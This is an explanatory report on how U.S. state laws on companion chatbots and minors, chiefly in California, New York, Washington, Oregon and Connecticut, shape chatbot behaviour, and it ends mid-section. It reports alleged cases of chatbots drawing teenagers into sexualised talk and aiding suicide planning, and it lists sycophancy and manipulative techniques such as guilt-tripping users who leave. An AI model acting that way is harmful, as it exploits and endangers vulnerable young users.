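# How U.S. state laws on children and chatbots are changing the way chatbots behave

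## Why did states turn to children's chatbots, and how can a law change what a chatbot says?

A companion chatbot is a computer program that gives human-like responses and can sustain a relationship with one user over many conversations. Between 2024 and 2026, several U.S. states, including California and New York, passed laws on how these programs may treat minors, usually defined as people under 18. The laws bind operators, the people or companies that make a chatbot available to users in the state. An operator may have built the underlying model or may rent it from another firm. By early December 2026, some of the duties applied, but the strictest had not yet taken effect.

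### Companions and assistants

Some companies offer chatbots as companions. Users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, have made millions of bots, some of which imitate parents, girlfriends or therapists, according to press reports quoted in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 300 (Padilla)* (2026), an analysis of one of the state's chatbot bills. Replika, another companion service, grew out of an attempt to recreate a dead friend.

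People use ChatGPT, a general assistant, mostly for practical tasks, but an assistant can serve as a companion without being designed as one. ChatGPT writes fluently in the first person, adapts to the user, and can draw on their earlier conversations, a feature known as persistent memory. OpenAI, its maker, noticed this effect while testing its GPT-4o model in 2024, when testers wrote things like "This is our last day together" to the model. The company warned that users might form social relationships with the model and feel less need for other people. California's legal definition accordingly depends on whether a system can meet a user's social needs, not on how its operator advertises it.

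How often people use ChatGPT this way is harder to settle. The committee's analysis quotes a 2024 magazine article whose writers examined a million ChatGPT logs and ranked sexual role-play as the second most popular use. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study of more than 1.1 million conversations, which found that information-seeking was among the heaviest uses, at 24.4%, and that relationships or personal reflection made up 1.9% of messages. The two findings are difficult to reconcile, and California's legislators were given the more alarming one. Still, ChatGPT handles so many messages that 1.9% of them is a large number. Practical use may have social effects as well. Zhao and colleagues asked 625 active ChatGPT users, most of whom used it mainly for productivity, to give up AI assistants for two weeks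 or one day. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group and saw more people in person.

### How many minors use chatbots

The newest national figures on children's AI use come from Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that campaigns on children and technology. It surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,211 people aged 9 to 17 and published the results on 27 October 2026. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) reports that 36% of 9-year-olds, 55% of 11-year-olds and 73% of 13-year-olds had used a chatbot or companion. The most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13. Nearly half of teenagers used AI in their free time every week, though only 11% of teenage users enjoyed it "a lot".

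Estimates of how many young people use chatbots for companionship vary widely. Pew Research Center surveyed U.S. teenagers aged 13 to 17 between 25 September and 9 October 2025 and found that 16% had used chatbots for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. Courthouse News reported that the survey covered 1,458 teenagers, 64% of whom used chatbots at all. The JED Foundation, a mental health charity, found much higher numbers when it surveyed 5,500 students aged 9 to 17. According to OPB's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026), nearly two-thirds of them used chatbots both for schoolwork and either as companions or when stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed. The children's mental health organisation CHC cited an earlier Common Sense Media figure, from 2025, that 72% of teenagers had tried an AI companion at least once.

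Most of this spread probably comes from differences in the questions. A student who asks ChatGPT before a chemistry test whether everything will be all right could count in the JED figure but not consider the exchange emotional support when Pew asks. A legislator could accurately cite either 12% or 72%. Gallup's figure falls in between, but it describes a different population. That November, Gault (2026) reported in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* that Gallup had surveyed about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and 68% had asked it for advice. Many respondents were adults, most of the countries were not the United States, and young Americans, Canadians and Britons were the least interested in AI.

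The Gallup survey found that people who used AI as a friend were lonelier, and the JED survey found that students who turned to AI in distress reported poorer mental health and more past suicidal thoughts. Neither survey can show whether chatbots make young people unhappy or unhappy young people seek out chatbots, as researchers at both organisations pointed out.

### The cases that moved legislators

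Statistics of this kind seldom produce a law on their own. Two deaths did much more.

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Google and Character Technologies, the maker of Character.AI. According to the ABA Journal's *Google and chatbot maker settle lawsuit*, she alleged that a chatbot had enticed her son into sexualised conversations and prompted him to kill himself. Those allegations remain unproven. The bot played a character from *Game of Thrones*. In January 2026 the companies agreed in principle to settle her suit and several others. Fortune (2026) found no admission of liability in the court filings, and the companies did not disclose the terms. The federal court then dismissed Garcia's case, giving the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the suit, according to JURIST's *Google and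 Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from Orange County, California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 26 August. Their lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2025) say that Adam first used ChatGPT for help with homework. The complaint alleges that over some months the program became his "confidant and therapist" (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*) and then helped him plan his death. The Center for Humane Technology, an advocacy group that advised the family's lawyers, says in its *Litigation Case Study* that OpenAI's self-harm flags on the account increased tenfold while the conversation continued.

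In its answer to the court that November, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused the death. It argued that Adam had described suicidal thoughts going back years before he used the chatbot, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The two accounts can both be true, since a chatbot can repeatedly recommend a crisis line and still keep talking in between. The courts have yet to decide whether OpenAI is liable. A February 2026 order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), coordinated the Raine suit with others against the company in California, and by 1 December there were 33 of them, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

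Twelve days before the Raines sued, Reuters reported that internal rules at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, allowed its chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". The California Senate Judiciary Committee later quoted those words to explain why the state needed tighter law. A company sued over a terrible conversation can blame a malfunction or a weakened safeguard, but it can hardly do so when its own written policy allowed such conversations. The Meta story suggested that at least some of what worried parents resulted from company choices, which a legislature could hope to change.

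### Where an operator can change behaviour

Operators do not write a chatbot's replies in advance, so a law cannot simply remove a sentence. But operators can intervene at several points between the model and the user. Suppose a 15-year-old asks a chatbot to be her boyfriend.

The deepest place to change a chatbot's replies is the model's training. A language model learns from a huge body of text which words tend to follow which. Developers then train it further, rewarding some kinds of reply and penalising others to make the kinds they want more likely. This could make the model inclined to decline the role of boyfriend whenever the conversation contains signs of youth, such as a mention of tenth grade. *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) describes similar work by OpenAI to train ChatGPT to recognise distress and guide people towards real-world support. But training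 can't guarantee a particular reply, and the girl may get a different answer if she calls it a story or asks repeatedly. Training is also slow, and an operator that rents its model may have little control over it.

Standing instructions, often called a system prompt, are much quicker to change. The operator places this text ahead of the conversation, and the user normally does not see it. On a character app, it can define the persona, including a name, a temperament and perhaps a romantic interest in the user. The operator can remove the romantic interest in an afternoon, or add an instruction for minors' accounts to stay friendly and refuse romance. The model usually follows such instructions, though it can stray from them in long conversations or when users persist.

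A filter is a separate program that checks what the girl types, or the model's draft reply before she sees it. It may then block the message, substitute a fixed response or alert a human reviewer. Filters are good at catching sexually explicit replies but worse at catching romance, because "I missed you today" looks harmless on its own and is romantic only in light of the previous three weeks of conversation. The Raine complaint is largely about filters. It alleges that OpenAI could identify and stop dangerous conversations, and already used such technology against requests for copyrighted material, but chose not to use it for self-harm. If the allegation about the flags is right, the system detected the danger and the failure was in deciding how to respond.

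Account settings determine which version of the product the girl gets. An operator that believes she is 15 can put her in a teen mode, with different rules and defaults from the adult version. The operator can remove romantic characters from the menu, and a parent can set a time limit. The operator can also switch off persistent memory, without which a chatbot boyfriend is hard to sustain. All of this depends on the operator knowing her age. If she entered a false birth year and nothing else reveals her age, she gets the adult version.

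Finally, the operator can add to what appears on the screen, such as a notice that the user is talking to software, a reminder to take a break, or a link to a crisis line. These notices need not change the text the model generates. They are also the easiest measure for an outsider to check, since anyone with an account can use the chatbot long enough to see whether they appear.

### From a statute to a reply

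California's first companion chatbot law, SB 243 of 2025, imposes duties that affect different layers. When the operator knows a user is a minor, the screen must disclose that the chatbot is AI and, by default, show a reminder at least every three hours to take a break. The law also requires a crisis protocol for responding to talk of suicide or self-harm, which in practice needs some way to detect such talk behind the screen. The operator must also take "reasonable measures" to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or directly stating that the minor should engage in sexual conduct, but it can choose its own mix of training, instructions and filters. These duties don't stop the chatbot from agreeing to be the 15-year-old's boyfriend, as long as it avoids this sexual content and she gets the required reminders.

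Later proposals went further. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) examined a draft of another California bill that April. The draft called for default settings that only a parent could change and for measures against "overly sycophantic" replies to children. Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to flatter or agree with the user at the expense of accuracy or safety. It is hard to filter because no single compliment is the problem, so an operator would more likely have to address it through training or standing instructions.

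The wording of a duty matters as much as the layer it applies to. SB 243 requires operators to take reasonable measures against forbidden material, while SB 300, a bill from January 2026, would have required them to prevent it. The trade group TechNet and its allies objected that this fundamentally changed the legal standard, and on that narrow point they were right. Nobody can guarantee that a probabilistic model will never produce a given reply, so an operator with an absolute duty to prevent one has reason to add more safeguards or withdraw a feature from minors altogether. The phrase "knows is a minor" is just as important. Under this standard, which lawyers call actual knowledge, an operator that does not know a user is 15 owes her none of the duties specific to minors.

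A duty also needs somebody to enforce it. The attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, is the main enforcer of state consumer law, and can sue a company for unfair or deceptive practices and ask a court for penalties or an injunction, which is an order to change its conduct. In some states local prosecutors can do the same. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the coordinated suits that eight attorneys general filed against OpenAI on 14 October 2026. But an attorney general's office has limited staff and many other companies to watch, and it may decline a case for reasons unrelated to its merits.

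A private right of action lets an injured person sue under the statute without waiting for the state. Before any chatbot law existed, the Garcia and Raine families had to sue under older, more general law. The complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025) contains seven claims, including defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death. On most of these, the parents must persuade a court that ChatGPT was defective or its maker careless, and that this led to their son's death. Under SB 243, a plaintiff must show that the operator breached a listed duty and that the breach caused an injury. The court can then order the operator to comply and award lawyers' fees, plus actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The SB 1119 draft would have let public prosecutors seek up to $15,000 for each intentional violation, and it counted each missed notice that a child was talking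 to an AI as a separate violation.

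## What did the first laws require, and how far do the states agree?

The first state rules on chatbots were about honesty towards customers. Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act of 2024 required a business that uses generative AI to say so when a customer asks. In 2025 Utah added HB 452, which covers chatbots that offer mental health support. The *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026), a running table from a think tank called the Future of Privacy Forum, lists the law's main parts. Operators must disclose that the chatbot is not human, and the law restricts both advertising in conversations and the use of chat logs for advertising. For Maine's LD 1727, also from 2025, the table lists only a duty to disclose that a chatbot is not a person. Neither state made these duties depend on the user's age.

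New York passed the first law written for AI companions. A state senator introduced the underlying bills in 2024, and legislators put their provisions into the state budget in May 2025, according to Gonzalez (2025), in *Senator Kristen Gonzalez’s Leading Chatbot Liabilities Legislation Included in 25-26 State Budget*. The law, Article 47 of the General Business Law, took effect on 5 November 2025 and gives operators two duties, which apply whatever the user's age. Under the New York State Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701*, the operator must make reasonable efforts to detect talk of suicide or self-harm, and must refer the user to a service such as 988, the national crisis line. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) requires the operator to tell users that they are not communicating with a human. The operator must give this notice at the start of an interaction,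 though not more than once a day, and repeat it at least every three hours while the interaction continues.

The New York State Legislature's *Section 1700* (2025) covers only systems designed to simulate a sustained human relationship by remembering the user to personalise the conversation, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. A system must do all three. Character.AI's girlfriend characters probably do. ChatGPT is a harder case because it mostly waits for the user to raise a subject, and because New York excludes systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical help. OpenAI could reasonably argue that Article 47 does not apply to ChatGPT.

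Only the attorney general has express power to enforce Article 47, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day under the New York State Legislature's *Section 1703*. The money goes to a suicide prevention fund, according to Fenwick's *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*.

### California's SB 243, clause by clause

California's law covers chatbots based on what they can do, regardless of what their makers designed them for. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 13 October 2025, applies to AI systems that give adaptive, human-like responses and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by showing human-like features and being able to sustain a relationship over several conversations. Unlike New York's law, it can cover a chatbot that never asks about a user's feelings.

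The law exempts bots that people use only for customer service, business operations, productivity, research or technical assistance. People use ChatGPT for all of these purposes, but some also want company from it, so this exemption probably does not cover it. Gluck (2026) likewise concludes in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* that this kind of definition may capture tutors and general assistants. The law also exempts video game characters that talk only about the game and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sex, and smart speakers that neither sustain a relationship nor give replies likely to stir emotion.

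Several duties protect users of every age. If a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the chatbot was human, the operator must clearly notify users that it isn't. An app that already plainly labels its characters as AI may therefore not have to give adults any further notice. The operator must also warn that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors, and this warning must appear wherever people can access the service.

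An operator without a crisis protocol must stop its chatbot from engaging with users at all. The protocol must aim to prevent content about suicide or self-harm, and it must include a referral to a hotline or text line when a user expresses thoughts of either. The operator must publish the protocol's details online. California also requires "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal ideation, but it doesn't specify any methods or set a minimum detection rate.

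The operator has further duties to users it knows are minors. It must tell them that they are talking to an AI, even if nobody could mistake it for a person. Every three hours, it must also remind them to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. The reminder applies to "continuing" interactions, but Gluck points out that the law does not define the term. If a girl chats for two hours, eats dinner and then chats for two more, the operator has to guess whether the three-hour count restarted after dinner.

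The last of the three, on sexual content, covers only explicit images and "directly stating" that the minor should engage in explicit conduct. As worded, it doesn't cover a written love scene between a chatbot's character and a 15-year-old girl's character if the chatbot never tells the girl herself to do anything, though a court could read the clause more broadly. SB 243 also has no rule on flattery or emotional pressure. Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) lists the absence of stronger limits on manipulative engagement as a main difference between California's law and its successors.

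Most of SB 243 has applied since 1 January 2026, but its reporting duty starts on 1 July 2027. Operators must then report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they issued and what protocols they use for handling suicidal talk. The office must publish the data. Referral counts will be hard to interpret, since a high count could result from many distressed users, sensitive detection or a filter that wrongly flags text such as song lyrics.

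Anyone injured by a violation can sue for the relief described earlier. The act itself names no public enforcer. It leaves other legal duties and remedies in place, so a family can still bring negligence or product liability claims like those the Raines brought.

### The bill Newsom vetoed

On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed a stricter children's bill, AB 1064. It would have barred operators from offering a child any companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of certain listed harms, including encouraging self-harm and engaging in erotic interactions. Newsom considered the bill too broad and warned in his veto message that its prohibitions might amount to a ban on children's use of conversational bots in California, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking SB5* (2026).

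Every operator can foresee that its safeguards will sometimes fail. If "foreseeably" in AB 1064 covered those failures, a company could have been confident of complying only by keeping children out, which is roughly what Newsom feared. Supporters could fairly reply that the word would still have excluded freak events. The same drafting appeared in Connecticut a few months later.

### The laws of 2026

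Ten more states passed laws in 2026. Washington and Oregon were first, in March, and both laws passed easily. Washington's House approved its bill 74–21. Oregon's bill passed the Senate 26–1 and the House 52–0, according to JD Supra's *Oregon SB 1546* (2026). Idaho, Nebraska, Iowa, Georgia, Colorado, Connecticut, Rhode Island and Hawaii followed.

Legislators borrowed heavily from one another, and the laws fall into families by what they cover. Oregon copied New York's three-part definition almost unchanged. Washington used California's but dropped the reference to social needs, so its law covers any chatbot that gives human-like responses and can sustain a relationship. That includes services such as ChatGPT and Claude, according to OPB's *Washington passes new AI laws to crack down on misinformation, protect minors* (2026). Connecticut then adopted Washington's definition with more exemptions.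 One exempts a company that supplies a model to another business, to the extent that the supplier doesn't alone decide how the model reaches users. The duty then falls on the business running the app.

The laws in Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover more chatbots. They apply to any bot that "simulates human conversation and interaction", subject to exemptions, even if it does not sustain a relationship with the user (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, 2026). According to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026), Idaho's act closely follows Nebraska's.

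The difference matters most for general assistants. The same version of ChatGPT could be regulated in Washington and arguably not in Oregon, because Oregon's law applies to chatbots that are designed to simulate companionship and that ask users unsolicited emotional questions.

The first table compares five laws. New York's and California's are in force, while the other three begin on 1 January 2027.

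| | New York | California | Washington | Oregon | Connecticut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 5 November 2025 | 1 January 2026; reports from 1 July 2027 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Products covered | Systems designed to simulate a relationship through three listed behaviours | Human-like chatbots capable of meeting social needs | Human-like chatbots able to sustain a relationship | Systems designed to simulate a relationship through three listed behaviours | Human-like chatbots able to sustain a relationship, with more exemptions |
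| Notice that the chatbot is AI | At the start and every 3 hours | If a user could be misled; always for known minors, and every 3 hours | At the start and every 3 hours; hourly for minors | If a user could take it for human; always for minors, and every 3 hours | If a user could take it for human: a permanent label, or notices every 3 hours (hourly for minors) |
| Sexual content and minors | No rule | Explicit images; directly telling the minor to engage in explicit conduct | Explicit content; suggestive dialogue | Explicit images; suggesting explicit conduct; innuendo | Any romantic, erotic or explicit interaction |
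| Emotional manipulation of minors | No rule | No rule | Eight listed techniques | Simulated dependence; guilt or distress when the user leaves | Eight listed techniques |
| Engagement rewards for minors | No rule | No rule | No express rule | Rewards or affirmations meant to reinforce behaviour or maximise use | No express rule, but a limit on optimising engagement |
| Crisis duties | Detect and refer | Prevent harmful content, refer, publish the protocol | Detect (including eating disorders), refer, prevent harmful content, publish | Detect, refer, intervene further if the talk continues, publish | Detect (including imminent violence), refer, refer again if the talk continues, publish |
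| Enforcer | Attorney general | Injured people | Attorney general and injured people | Injured people | Attorney general |

Washington's limits on what a chatbot can say to a minor go further than New York's and California's. If a 15-year-old asks a chatbot to be her boyfriend, New York and California allow the operator to let it agree. From January, Washington will require an operator that knows her age to take reasonable measures against "mimicking romantic partnership". The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) lists this among eight manipulative techniques, along with excessive praise designed to foster attachment, prompts to come back for emotional support, and encouragement to keep secrets from parents. The list also covers a chatbot telling her it will be lonely without her when she says goodnight.

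Oregon's rule on simulated romance is less certain because it is clumsily drafted. The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) requires reasonable measures against statements that would make a reasonable person believe they were talking to another human, "including" statements that simulate romantic interest. An operator could argue that the clause doesn't cover a clearly labelled chatbot saying "I love you", because nobody would believe it was human. The legislature presumably wanted to stop simulated romance whether or not anyone was deceived, but a judge will have to reach that reading from the clause's wording. The bill is clearer about rewards. A daily streak that a minor loses by skipping a day would be an obvious target if its purpose was to keep her chatting.

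Connecticut copied Washington's list of eight techniques nearly item for item. It also requires operators to have measures in place to prevent "any romantic, erotic or sexually explicit interaction" with a minor. This requirement applies whether or not the minor was deceived or manipulated.

The other seven laws are in the second table. Hawaii's is already in force and the rest start in 2027.

| State | Start date | Products covered | Notice that the chatbot is AI | Extra duties towards minors | Crisis duties |
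|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | 2027 | Bots that simulate conversation | Every 3 hours | Yes | Detect, refer, escalate |
| Georgia | 2027 | Relationship-sustaining bots | Every 3 hours; hourly for minors | Yes, including parental tools | Detect (including eating disorders), refer, escalate |
| Hawaii | In force | Relationship-sustaining bots, with no business exemption | Yes; hourly notices for minors | Yes | Detect and refer, with evidence-based measurement |
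| Idaho | 1 July 2027 | Bots that simulate conversation | Yes; every 3 hours for minors | Yes, including parental tools | Detect and refer |
| Iowa | 2027 | Bots that simulate conversation | Every 3 hours | Yes | Detect and refer |
| Nebraska | 1 July 2027 | Bots that simulate conversation | Yes; every 3 hours for minors | Yes, including parental tools | Detect and refer |
| Rhode Island | 2027 | Relationship-sustaining bots | Every 3 hours | None | Detect (including risk to others) and refer |

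Tobey and colleagues found that these states, where they give minors extra protection, generally require reasonable measures against sexually explicit content, emotional manipulation, and rewards or other features that maximise engagement. The strength of the wording varies. Sources also disagree about how often Georgia requires notices. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) lists it among the states with the same three-hour interval for all users, while the Future of Privacy Forum's analysts record an hourly notice for minors there.

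All twelve laws require operators to tell users that the chatbot is a machine and to direct anyone who talks of suicide to a crisis service. Operators can meet most of these requirements with on-screen messages, without retraining their models. The laws differ more in how they regulate what the chatbot itself says. New York and Rhode Island have no special rules for minors, and California's rules for minors don't cover the chatbot's personality.

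Because of small differences between the laws, a company can also comply with one state's law and violate another's. Washington requires hourly notices for minors but no reminder to take a break, which California requires every three hours. A company that followed Washington's rule, assuming that hourly notices would satisfy every state, would violate California's law.

Crisis requirements improved somewhat between 2025 and 2026. OpenAI's defence in the Raine case relies partly on how often ChatGPT told Adam to seek help, and a law that requires only detection and referral gives that defence some support. Oregon's law also covers what happens after the referral. If the user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts, the operator's protocol must provide "additional intervention" based on clinical best practice. Colorado and Georgia also require escalation, and Connecticut requires a further referral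 consistent with clinical practice. None of these requirements guarantees that the chatbot will handle the rest of the conversation well. Gluck notes that Oregon never defines "additional intervention", so an operator does not know whether a second, longer message would be enough.

States also differ on when an operator's duties to minors apply. In California, the operator must know that the user is a minor. Washington's law also covers chatbots "directed to minors", a phrase it does not define, and the laws in Oregon and Connecticut also apply when an operator has reason to believe a user is under 18. A user who mentions her tenth-grade homework every evening could trigger Oregon's duties without stating her age. Colorado and Georgia go further and require some operators to estimate users' ages.

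Oregon gives injured people the same damages as California. Washington made a violation an unfair practice under its general consumer law. Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) explains that this lets both consumers and the attorney general sue, although the chatbot act sets no fixed sum for damages. Colorado's attorney general released proposed rules on 11 August to add detail to that state's law.

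### What Connecticut's bot must be "capable of"

Connecticut's law is less strict than its reputation, which comes from an earlier draft. That committee draft, the Connecticut General Assembly's *sSB5 / File No. 338* (2026), would have forbidden companions for minors if it was "reasonably foreseeable" that the bot "is capable of" any of eight harmful kinds of interaction. The test is not in the law, but DLA Piper, a law firm, wrote on 7 May that the state would apply it. Tobey and colleagues, who work at the firm, repeated this in September and treated Connecticut as the exception among the twelve states.

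Connecticut's draft is the clearest example of a legislature trying to regulate what a model could do instead of what its operator did. Suppose an operator tests its chatbot with 10,000 simulated conversations in which a teenager asks for romance, and the chatbot goes along with it in two of them. In a state that requires reasonable measures, that result would be good evidence for the operator. Under Connecticut's draft, it would be evidence against the operator, because it shows that the chatbot is capable of a romantic interaction and makes another one foreseeable.

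Offering the product to a minor would itself have been a violation, even if the child never saw a romantic reply. Each violation would have carried a civil penalty of up to $25,000, and parents could also have sued for punitive damages. The draft covered practically any chatbot that simulates human conversation. An operator could have protected itself by reasonably determining that the user was an adult, and for a general-purpose model there was hardly any other safe option. DLA Piper concluded that the measure might function as a ban on chatbots for under-18s, which seems right as a reading of the draft.

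As amended by the Senate, the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) instead lets an operator serve minors if it has taken measures that "meet or exceed industry standards" to prevent the listed behaviour. The operator with two failures in 10,000 can now defend itself by showing what it did and how that compares with the rest of the industry. The amendment also narrowed the definition of a companion and removed the provision for private suits.

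The final act also dropped some specific prohibitions. The draft would have stopped a chatbot from putting validation of a minor's beliefs ahead of "factual accuracy or the user's safety", which is close to a definition of sycophancy. The final act covers only excessive praise, and only when it is intended to prolong the interaction. A chatbot that praises a 14-year-old's mistaken history essay probably breaks no rule if the praise isn't intended to keep her online, though one that calls her plan to stop eating lunch brilliant might still break the separate rule on disordered eating.

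The act also does not define "industry standards". If most companies do little, an operator can meet the standard by doing little too. If the largest companies improve their safeguards, the legal duty may become stricter without another vote by the Connecticut legislature. This makes the rule flexible but awkward to enforce before an accepted standard exists.

The confusion over the test is understandable, because the official analysis of the amended bill was inconsistent. The Connecticut General Assembly (2026) published it on 22 April with a summary that still referred to companions "capable of certain actions", although it correctly described the new rule about measures several pages later. A lawyer who read only the summary would have advised clients on a ban that the state had already abandoned. Hunton's *Connecticut Signs Comprehensive AI Bill into Law* (2026) dates the enactment to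 27 May.

### Claiming to be human in Washington

Washington's law covers both the on-screen notice that a companion chatbot is not human and what the chatbot itself says. Operators must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from claiming to be human, including when somebody asks, and from producing any other output that conflicts with the notice. This rule applies to adults as well as minors. Tobey and colleagues describe it as the furthest any of the twelve states has gone on disclosure, since several others impose such a rule only for minors.

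An adult role-playing with a chatbot might ask its character, a ship's doctor, whether he is a real person, and the chatbot might stay in character and say yes. In California, a clear notice that the chatbot is AI would satisfy the disclosure duty, and SB 243 does not address the doctor's answer. In Washington, the operator must try to prevent that answer. Washington's law has no exception for fiction, even if the user wrote the character and knows she is talking to an AI.

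The bar on conflicting output could reach further. A chatbot that says "My mother rang this morning" doesn't claim to be human, but it implies it. Character apps produce sentences like that constantly, so a strict reading would ban most of their output. A more sensible reading would treat the remark as fiction unless it answered a sincere question, though the operator would then need to tell sincere questions from questions within the story. The safe design is for the chatbot to step out of character whenever a user asks if it is human. This briefly interrupts the story, which seems a small drawback if some users really are unsure.

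An earlier version, the Washington State Legislature's *SHB 2225*, would have required operators to "prohibit and prevent" such claims. The final act requires only reasonable measures to do so, so a single false answer does not prove a violation. Washington weakened its requirement in much the same way as Connecticut.

Connecticut's final act contains the same prohibition as Washington's in almost the same words, and both apply to users of any age. Comparisons based on the bill's earlier draft omit it because that draft required only notices. Oregon's version protects only minors, but it also covers claims to be sentient and misrepresentations about the chatbot's capabilities or training data.

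### Counting the laws

The November edition of the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) put the year's total at nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states. JD Supra had reported 78 bills in 27 states in the spring, and Gluck and Fryc had reported 98 in 34 states by August. These counts cover bills introduced, including bills on therapy bots and general chatbots as well as companions, and many never passed the chamber where they started. Arizona's legislature passed one in 2026, but Governor Katie Hobbs vetoed it.

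Counts of enacted laws are much smaller, and they vary. In May, DLA Piper called Connecticut the seventh state with a companion law, leaving out Nebraska, whose act dates from 14 April. In June, MultiState reported that twelve states had passed such laws in 2026, but it named eleven, including California, which had passed its law in 2025. In August, Gluck and Fryc listed sixteen enacted laws, and in September, Tobey and colleagues counted twelve states.

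The last two figures are consistent. Gluck and Fryc's sixteen laws come from fifteen states, because New York appears twice. Tobey and colleagues leave three of those states, Maine, New Hampshire and Utah, out of their group of companion laws. Without those three, both lists contain the same twelve states.

The total would be higher if it included laws that deal only with mental health chatbots. Tobey and colleagues count at least eight, including laws in Nevada, Illinois and Tennessee, but these laws mostly concern bots that pose as therapists or offer therapy. Only three of the companion laws, those of New York, California and Hawaii, already bind operators in early December 2026. Two stricter measures, California's SB 1119 and New York's S9051, were still listed as pending in August.

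## What do the newest California and New York laws forbid a chatbot to do?

Governor Newsom signed California's SB 1119 on 10 September 2026, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's S9051B on 28 October. Neither law binds operators yet. Under the signed text, New York's prohibitions start on 1 January 2027, and most of California's new duties start on 1 July 2027.

New York's law mainly lists things a chatbot may not do with a minor. California's law also lists forbidden replies, but it adds requirements for testing, default settings, parental controls and audits.

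### New York's twelve unsafe features

New York's 2025 companion law, Article 47, covers only systems designed to simulate a relationship. The new Article 48, set out in the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), covers any generative AI system that people talk to in ordinary language and that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". ChatGPT could arguably escape Article 47, but it clearly fits this description. Article 48 exempts systems that a business uses internally. It also exempts bots offered solely for customer service, such as a bank's help bot, or for efficiency, research or technical assistance, but only if they cannot respond on other topics. An assistant that helps with chemistry homework is therefore not exempt if it can also discuss a break-up.

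The law lists twelve "unsafe AI companion features". Under two of them, a chatbot may not suggest that it is a real or fictional character who is human, alive or able to feel human emotions, and it may not deceive minors about its "mechanical and non-sentient nature". The legal test for deception includes "credulous and unthinking minors", so a label that a 16-year-old understands may not be enough if a 7-year-old would not understand it. Character apps could no longer offer minors most of their characters, because even a nonhuman character such as a talking dragon is presented as alive.

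The chatbot also may not state or imply that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user, or the role of an authority figure. This means it can't present itself as a boyfriend or best friend, or apparently as a tutor or running coach. The attorney general can issue regulations prohibiting other features that simulate companionship.

Three more clauses regulate the tone of ordinary conversation. The chatbot may not give replies framed as its personal opinions or emotional appeals, even if the user asks for them. It may not "engage in flattery or sycophancy". It may not ask about or comment on the user's emotions, beyond responding directly to what the user wrote.

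The memory rule bars a chatbot from using information about a minor's health, well-being or "matters personal to the user" if it acquired the information more than twelve hours earlier or in any previous session. Because of the second condition, the rule can apply well before twelve hours have passed. A girl who closes the app and returns twenty minutes later has probably started a new session, though the law does not define "session." Parents cannot waive the rule.

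Few people would defend the remaining four features: promoting or facilitating suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug and alcohol abuse; encouraging secrecy, isolation or avoidance of professional help; pursuing engagement at the expense of safety guardrails; and producing sexually explicit content.

Most other states ask operators to take reasonable measures against such replies. New York instead makes it unlawful to provide an unsafe feature to a minor, or to anyone whose age the operator has not established by an accepted method. A court or a regulation will have to settle whether this ban covers mistakes. If an operator trains its model never to flatter children, and the model still tells a boy that he is a genius, the operator could argue that a stray reply is not a "design feature". The attorney general could answer that the definition covers features that generate such replies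 "at any point" in an interaction.

The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, but the law does not specify whether violations are counted per reply, per conversation or per child. A court can also order a company to give up profits, pay damages, and destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. Minors and their parents cannot sue under the law themselves.

### From a ban on "I" to a ban on opinions

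Senator Kristen Gonzalez introduced the bill on 27 January after developing it with the attorney general's office and Common Sense Media, according to the New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill to Protect Minors from AI Chatbots*. The first draft, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), would have barred a chatbot from describing itself with personal pronouns such as "I", "my" and "me", making a sentence like "I can help with that" unlawful. It would also have barred the chatbot from suggesting that it was any character, human or not.

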